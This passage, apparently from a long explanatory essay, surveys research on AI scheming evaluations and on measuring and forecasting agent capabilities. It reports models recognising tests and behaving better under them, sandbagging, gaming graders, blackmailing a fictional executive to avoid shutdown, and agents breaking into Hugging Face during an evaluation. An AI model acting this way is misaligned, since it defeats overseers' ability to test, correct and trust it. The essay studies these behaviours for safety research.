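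If developers train this model and it stops underperforming, it may have lost the tendency, or it may now recognise the note as a trap. In a hypothetical example, a model misbehaves in 10% of the tests it mistakes for real situations and in 1% of those it recognises as tests. Before training it recognises 20% of them, so evaluators see misbehaviour in 8.2% of runs (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 1%). After training it recognises 80%, and the rate falls by about two-thirds, to 2.8%, even though the model is exactly as likely as before to misbehave when it thinks the situation is real.

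Evaluators could look only at the runs where the model does not mention being tested. This helps, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and the scenarios it fails to recognise as tests may differ in other ways from those it does recognise.

### Evaluation awareness

This recognition is called evaluation awareness. Much of the early evidence came from showing models transcripts and asking whether each came from a test, which they could often tell. Summerfield and colleagues objected that sorting other people's transcripts is different from knowing that you are being tested yourself. They pointed out that an image classifier can tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones without knowing whether the computer it runs on is indoors.

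Later observations are harder to dismiss this way, because the models' outputs refer to evaluation without prompting. Apollo found in August 2025 that GPT-5 regularly reasoned about the purpose of its evaluations. The next month it reported strong evaluation awareness in a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, along with evidence of sandbagging. In May 2026 Meta's Muse Spark showed the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had observed.

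According to Apollo Research's *We Need a Science of Scheming* (2026), models often behave better when they think somebody is testing them. Apollo is trying to counter this by making tests more realistic, giving models false beliefs about their situation, and intervening on their internal signals, but it doesn't expect any of these methods to work indefinitely. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovarik, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes using game theory to examine what a test result can show if the system understands its situation and reasons strategically about it.

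The bias could also go in the opposite direction. A model that thinks a scenario is fictional might behave worse than it would in a real one, because a villain seems to fit the story.

### Role-play and weak controls

This second possibility is close to the main objection to this research. Summerfield and colleagues compare the research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Herb Terrace, a psychologist who had hoped to succeed with a chimpanzee called Nim, reviewed the recordings and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realising it. The critics suspect that people who write scheming scenarios do something similar. They cite insider trading as an example of a story in which misconduct would help the model achieve its assigned goal. If the model then misbehaves, it may be pursuing an aim of its own or acting out the role the story suggests.

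They propose changing the story while keeping its structure. For example, a model could be told to recommend one dessert and then given evidence that another is better. Nobody would consider the model dangerous if it wavered between the two, yet in some reported cases of scheming, the model likewise faces two conflicting instructions and sometimes follows the wrong one. Researchers could run both versions to measure how much of the effect comes from the menacing story.

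The 2023 paper's "existence proof" caveat partly answers this, since a single case is enough to show that something can happen. Summerfield and colleagues quote the caveat with approval, but reply that it doesn't stop other people from citing such work as firmer evidence than it is. They also want to know whether the behaviour repeats, because one wrong line call does not make a tennis player a cheat.

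In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, researchers behind similar studies defended the method. Aengus Lynch led an Anthropic study in which models blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being shut down. He said the team had deliberately removed the harmless ways for a model to save itself, but that it could always have accepted being replaced. That answers the charge that the researchers ordered the blackmail, but the study's defenders don't claim to know how often a model would face such a situation outside the laboratory. Sören Mindermann, who also worked on the study, accepted that machine-learning researchers need better training in experimental design, but said models change so fast that quick exploratory work will remain necessary.

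I find it useful here to separate the question of motive from the question of harm.

If an agent with access to a real brokerage account makes an illegal trade, the trade is real even if the agent was playing a part. Summerfield and colleagues grant that a model that schemes only because it is following instructions could still do harm. They find it much less worrying than one that forms bad goals unprompted, because people can tell a compliant model what to do. This is less reassuring when the instructions conflict, as they easily can for an agent with both a profit target and a duty to obey the law.

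Gupta and colleagues sort the claims by three kinds of evidence. Behavioural evidence shows that a model did something at a certain rate in a certain setting. Functional evidence shows that the behaviour reliably has a harmful effect in plausible use. For deception, this usually means testing whether it misleads actual people. Causal evidence shows why the behaviour happens, and requires changing the suspected cause to see whether the behaviour changes too. By this standard, the insider-trading study offers behavioural evidence, which Gupta and colleagues consider enough to justify monitoring and further investigation, but not a claim about what the model intended.

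Even behavioural evidence of deception requires a scenario that gives the model the relevant facts. An audit of DeceptionBench, a collection of 150 scenarios, found 27 in which at least one version left out the fact the model was supposed to lie about. In one, a client asks for help presenting a fake donation certificate to the tax authority, but the model isn't told that the certificate is fake. A model that helps has not knowingly deceived anyone. The insider-trading scenario avoids this problem because the model has received the tip.

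The UK AI Security Institute still uses staged tests itself. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave four models the role of research assistant at an AI company and tested whether they would sabotage safety research and whether they could distinguish the tests from real deployment. Monitoring real use addresses the worry about deployment more directly. The LessWrong post *we should start looking for scheming in the wild* proposes monitoring for cases, including minor ones, where a model chooses a covert strategy. The main aim is to learn how common such cases are.

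### Apollo's turn to a "science of scheming"

In its January 2026 agenda, Apollo Research explains that its early tests were artificial because older models poorly understood their circumstances, so evaluators had to give them information about oversight directly. The models also rarely considered consequences beyond the task at hand. Evaluators therefore measured substitutes for scheming, such as covert actions. Recent models need less prompting, which makes more direct tests possible but also makes the tests easier for them to recognise.

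The agenda focuses mainly on training. Developers can reward only behaviour that looks good to them. If a model earns more reward by working out what its grader will score highly, training will strengthen that habit, which Apollo calls "oversight gaming". Oversight gaming doesn't require a hidden long-term goal, so it is easier to study than full deceptive alignment. Apollo wants to find out whether it increases with model size or the variety of training. In one of Apollo's hypothetical examples, gaming is at first harder to learn than doing the task properly, but the skill carries over between training environments, so with enough of them a small initial tendency could become the model's main strategy.

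According to Apollo Research's summary of a 2026 study, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues found that the reinforcement learning used to produce commercial models increases reward-seeking. Visible misbehaviour has been falling in the same period, so a model that scores better on a staged test could have better aims or could be better at guessing what the grader wants.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that testing a finished model would fail if the model were good at choosing when to misbehave and its reasoning were too obscure for evaluators to predict what it would do in other situations. Evaluators could still catch a model that lacked either property. A model with both might have been easier to catch halfway through training, before it learned to hide the signs or its developers unknowingly trained it to hide them.

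Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to test intermediate versions, inspect the training data and review how developers responded to warning signs. Those responses matter because a developer who finds alarming reasoning might train the model on examples of nicer reasoning. Each fix may be reasonable, but after enough of them it becomes hard to tell whether the model has improved or has only learned to write differently.

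Tests just before release can also come too late. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," Hobbhahn told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Apollo Research cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Apollo argues that testing the final version could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development.

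Apollo admits that nobody yet knows how to assess a training run for scheming. Evaluators need to see some training runs to develop a method, but developers have little reason to share their most valuable secrets before a method is proven. Apollo suggests starting with old runs, or with data from a short stretch of training when a model's behaviour changed sharply.

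## Mentored research: measuring and forecasting what agents can do

In January 2023 Scheurer commented that AI safety was held back by a shortage of senior researchers, and that independent work without supervision rarely produces them. MATS exists largely to provide that supervision. Its Summer 2024 cohort brought about 90 newcomers and 40 mentors together for ten weeks of research in Berkeley. Scheurer and Hobbhahn were both mentors in the evaluations track, which MATS described as testing for dangerous capabilities such as sophisticated deception. The two papers they supervised together are about agents' general capabilities rather than their propensity to deceive. One covers how to estimate an agent's chance of completing a task it nearly always fails, and the other covers how to forecast the performance of future agents.

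Axel Højmark and Govind Pimpale worked on both papers, and Arjun Panickssery worked on the first. Scheurer had the original idea for the second and drew up its first roadmap, while Højmark and Pimpale ran the experiments. Højmark later joined Apollo, whose 2025 advertisement, *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, lists him on the same team as Scheurer. He was also the first author of their 2026 study of reward-seeking. Scheurer hoped supervision would lead to careers like this, though Højmark might have had the same career without it.

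### Estimating rare successes

Agents have to get many steps right in a row, so small improvements in per-step reliability can have large effects. An agent that gets each of 20 steps right 90% of the time will finish the task 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it will finish 82% of the time. If evaluators could measure very low success rates accurately, they might notice a dangerous ability before it seemed to emerge suddenly.

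The obvious way to estimate an agent's success rate is to run the whole task many times and count the successes. This estimate is unbiased, but if the success rate is P, the first success takes 1/P runs on average. That is impractical when a task lasts hours and the agent succeeds once in several hundred thousand attempts. In 2024 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed some shortcuts, and Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) examined two of them in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*.

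The first is the milestone method. The evaluator divides the task into stages, measures how often the agent passes each one after completing those before it, and multiplies the rates:

P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁).

Suppose there are two milestones and the agent passes each 1 time in 20, for an overall success rate of 1 in 400. In 100 full runs, the evaluator has about a 78% chance of seeing no successes. A single success would give an estimate of 1%, four times the true rate. About 95 of the runs will fail at the first milestone and so provide no data on the second.

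With the milestone method, the evaluator runs the agent 100 times on the first stage and 100 times on the second, starting the second-stage runs from points where the agent has already passed the first. The total work is similar because each run covers only part of the task. In ten million simulated repetitions, this reduced the variance of the estimate by a factor of 9.5. The standard deviation fell from about 0.5 percentage points, twice the true rate of 0.25%, to about 0.16. Each additional milestone helps less, and eight are nearly as good as sixteen.

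### Why milestones miss successes

Højmark and colleagues tried the method on ten tasks that involved using a terminal, running Python code and solving logic and maths problems. They chose tasks in which each stage depended on the one before, which should have favoured the milestone method. GPT-4o attempted most of the tasks, and the older GPT-3.5 attempted some of the easier ones. They ran each task 100 times in full and made 100 attempts at each milestone.

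At first they counted a full run as successful only if the agent submitted the right value at every milestone, in order. Nine of the ten true success rates fell within the method's 97.5% confidence intervals. When they instead counted every run that ended with the right answer as successful, seven of the ten true rates were above the intervals.

Multiplying milestone rates gives the probability of success by one particular route and leaves out all others. An agent might do the steps in a different order. In one of DeepMind's own tasks, the agent was supposed to sign up for an online service before installing a piece of software, but either order would have worked. An agent might also skip a step. One of the fellows' milestones had only 12 possible answers, so an agent that had failed the earlier stages could still guess correctly 1 time in 12. Or it might work in unexpected units, as a model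 did when it used marathons per hour in a task where the fellows expected kilometres per hour.

The choice of starting point can also distort the estimate. In the one failure under strict grading, the agent passed the first milestone in seven of 100 attempts, and its solutions were poor. The true overall rate was 1%, but starting the second stage from those solutions gave an estimate of 0.1%, and starting it from a solution written by a person gave 4.3%.

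Milestones still suit tasks with only one sensible route, such as downloading a Bitcoin wallet program, creating a wallet and generating an address. But an agent that could do serious harm would probably be working on a more open-ended task, where milestones are likely to understate its abilities.

### The price of expert help

When an agent makes no progress even with milestones, DeepMind's next shortcut is to help it and measure how much help it needed. In the "expert best-of-N" method, the agent proposes N possible next actions, software ranks them from most to least probable, and an expert picks the first one that seems to make progress. Picking the i-th action on the list counts as log₂(i(i+1)) bits of help, so the first counts as 1 bit, the second as about 2.6 and the third as about 3.6.

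The formula comes from giving option i a probability of 1/(i(i+1)), so the probabilities are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1 over an infinite list. The evaluator multiplies the probabilities of the chosen options to estimate the agent's chance of completing the task alone.

The expert method counts even the first option as help, so every step at least halves the estimate, even when any of the options would have worked. After ten trivial steps, the estimate is below 0.1%. One of the ten tasks asked the agent to submit the number 1, double it, submit the result, and keep doubling. The agent reached the right answer 96% of the time, but the expert method put its chance at 0.4%.

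A different formula for converting bits to probabilities wouldn't solve this. Adding trivial steps to an easy task, such as printing "hello world" at the end, increases the number of bits it needs but hardly changes the success rate. With enough of these steps, the easy task needs as many bits as a hard one but is still much easier, so no formula based on bits alone can give the right probability for both.

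Højmark and colleagues explain the error using importance sampling, which Scheurer had also used to derive ILF. The weight p/q is an action's probability when the agent acts alone divided by its probability when the expert chooses. At a step where nearly every option works, the weight should be close to 1, but the expert method caps it at 1/2.

The fellows proposed the "expert completion ratio" as an alternative. At each step, the expert counts how many of ten sampled actions make progress, then continues from the best one. If five make progress at the first step and one does at the second, the estimate so far is roughly 5/10 × 1/10, or 5%. The table gives results for six of the ten tasks.

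| Task | Correct final answers | Milestone estimate | Expert best-of-N | Expert completion ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated doubling | 96% | 95.2% | 0.4% | 98.4% |
| Analysing food sales | 95% | 76.9% | 5.5% | 69.6% |
| Calculating a volume of freon | 91% | 55.6% | 0.2% | 23.9% |
| Following clues through folders | 79% | 39.2% | 0.4% | 36.7% |
| Debugging a program | 40% | 36.4% | 5.0% | 29.8% |
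| Modifying a program twice | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

The new method's estimates are usually closer than those of expert best-of-N, but still far too low on several tasks. The method assumes that an action the expert rejects can never lead to a solution, which becomes less plausible as models get better at correcting their mistakes. The fellows advised relying only on full runs for critical decisions. They also had little evidence about the very rare successes that motivated the project. They hoped eventually to measure rates as low as one in ten million, but the lowest true rate in their tests was 1%. The paper recommends borrowing methods from physics and engineering, where researchers have long estimated the probability of rare events.

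### Forecasting from release dates

The fellows' larger aim was to predict what later agents could do. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tried to do this in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* by extrapolating benchmark scores. They wanted to predict the best score at a given date, because the best models determine which jobs AI can automate and are the most likely to bring new risks.

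They compared six methods. Each starts from either the compute used to train a model or the model's release date. Some methods predict the benchmark score directly, while others first predict one of two measures of general ability and work out the score from that. The first measure, PC-1, is the single number that best summarises a model's results across many benchmarks. The second is the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. A model gains rating points when people choose its answer.

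The method that goes from date to Elo to benchmark uses two equations:

z = ct + d

y = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ez + f))),

where t is the release date, z the Elo rating and y the fraction of the benchmark solved. The other letters are constants that the team fitted to past results. Elo rises in a straight line, while the score follows an S-shaped curve because it can't fall below 0 or exceed 100%. The team fitted the line only to models that had set a new record when they came out, and the curve to all models.

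To test the methods, Pimpale and colleagues split 38 models into four groups in order of release date. They fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and finally to the first three to predict the fourth. The table shows the root-mean-square errors on six question-and-answer benchmarks, in percentage points.

| Starting point | Direct | Through Elo | Through PC-1 |
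|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

Release date with PC-1 performed best, but PC-1 requires results on a whole set of benchmarks. The team chose Elo, which came second and was public for almost every leading model, while developers had mostly stopped publishing their training compute. This was a weak test of long-range forecasting because some forecasts covered only two months and few models had set records. The team then used the method to forecast almost two years ahead on a different kind of benchmark.

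An agent's score depends on its scaffold, the software that prompts the model and connects it to tools. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the team's simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. The team therefore made a "low-elicitation" forecast from its own scaffold and a "high-elicitation" forecast that included the best published results.

### What happened to the forecasts

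The three benchmarks test practical skills. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems that people have checked. Cybench uses tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions. RE-Bench has seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and an expert's reference solution gets 1. In the original trials, people with relevant expertise matched or beat that solution in 24% of eight-hour attempts.

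Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best scores at the end of 2025 and the median predictions of 421 respondents to a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress.

| Benchmark | Low-elicitation forecast, January 2026 | High-elicitation forecast, January 2026 | Survey median | Best score, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
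| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | – | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The high-elicitation forecast for SWE-bench Verified was about 6 points too high. The AI Futures Project's scenario AI 2027 also overestimated progress, predicting a score of 85% by mid-2025, when the best model scored 74.5%, according to the project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. Pimpale and colleagues had expected a score of 90% around March 2026, and Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview shortly afterwards, on 7 April, according to *Claude Mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (2026).

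Progress on Cybench was much faster than they expected. Their central estimate for reaching 90% was December 2026, with a 95% interval that began in April 2026. That April, Mythos Preview solved all 35 tasks in the subset that Anthropic uses, each at the first attempt. According to AI World, Anthropic had already written in the system card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, that the benchmark was "no longer useful for tracking capability progression". The outcome was therefore at the edge of the interval or outside it.

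The forecast was that agents would reach a score of 1 on RE-Bench around December 2026, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed that score about a year earlier. The result covers only five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI notes that other leading models might have scored higher. The date falls within the forecast's 95% interval, but that interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, so this is weak evidence that the forecast was accurate.

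The low-elicitation forecasts did worst. For SWE-bench Verified, Pimpale and colleagues expected simple agents to reach 90% in January 2028. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists Claude Opus 5 at 97% on 1 September 2026, sixteen months earlier. Vals AI used Mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line, while the team's "simple" agent also had a Python shell and a file editor.

The team had warned that this might happen. Nearly all their data came from models that improved through larger initial training runs, but OpenAI's o1 had just shown that a model could also improve by reasoning at length before answering. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) says that some of its authors already thought the estimates were too conservative. Once developers trained models to plan and check their own work, a model with a plain command line could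 probably do much of what had previously required an elaborate scaffold.

Scaffolds still matter, especially for smaller models. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares results from a plain command line and from OpenAI's Codex on another set of software problems. GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% with the command line and 54.7% with Codex, while its smallest version went from 37.4% to 52.1%.

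The survey respondents came much closer on RE-Bench, and those with the highest forecasts tended to expect reasoning models to help with such tasks. An extrapolation from release dates can't reflect the effect of these models until they appear in the data. On Cybench, though, the survey median was even lower than the team's high-elicitation forecast. Some respondents had assumed that companies would be reluctant to report high scores on a test of hacking.

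### Apollo's scheming streams

Deception was more prominent in Apollo's later mentoring. For a subsequent cohort, MATS's *AI Evaluations* lists Hobbhahn, but not Scheurer, with three possible projects. In one, fellows would build a realistic demonstration of a model scheming without being told to. Another was about "honeypots", situations that offer a misaligned model an easy chance to misbehave. In the third, one team would propose safety measures and another would try to defeat them.

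By 2026, Apollo's streams at MATS had followed the company's turn to the "science of scheming". The listed mentors are Alexander Meinke, Apollo's head of research, and Teun van der Weij, who leads its work on how reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking. Meinke started in AI safety in MATS's fourth cohort, in 2023, and van der Weij took part in the fifth. They set the general direction of the projects, and each fellow is due one to two hours of individual meetings a week, according to MATS's *Apollo Research*.

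One proposed project resembles the earlier forecasting work. So far as Apollo knows, deceptive alignment has arisen only when researchers pushed models strongly towards it. Fellows would measure how much of this "handholding" a model needs, and whether more capable models need less. If the amount falls steadily as models become more capable, researchers might be able to predict when deceptive alignment will arise without any help. They would first need a way to measure handholding, which has no equivalent of an Elo rating.

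Another project would test whether reward-seeking arises because thinking about the reward slightly improves a model's results in training. Fellows would build simple environments where they can control how much such reasoning helps, and see whether reward-seeking increases when it helps more.

Apollo is in a hurry because it expects AI to automate much of AI research before any system becomes superintelligent. According to MATS's *Apollo Research Science of Scheming*, the aim is to ensure that the first automated researcher does not produce a scheming superintelligence.
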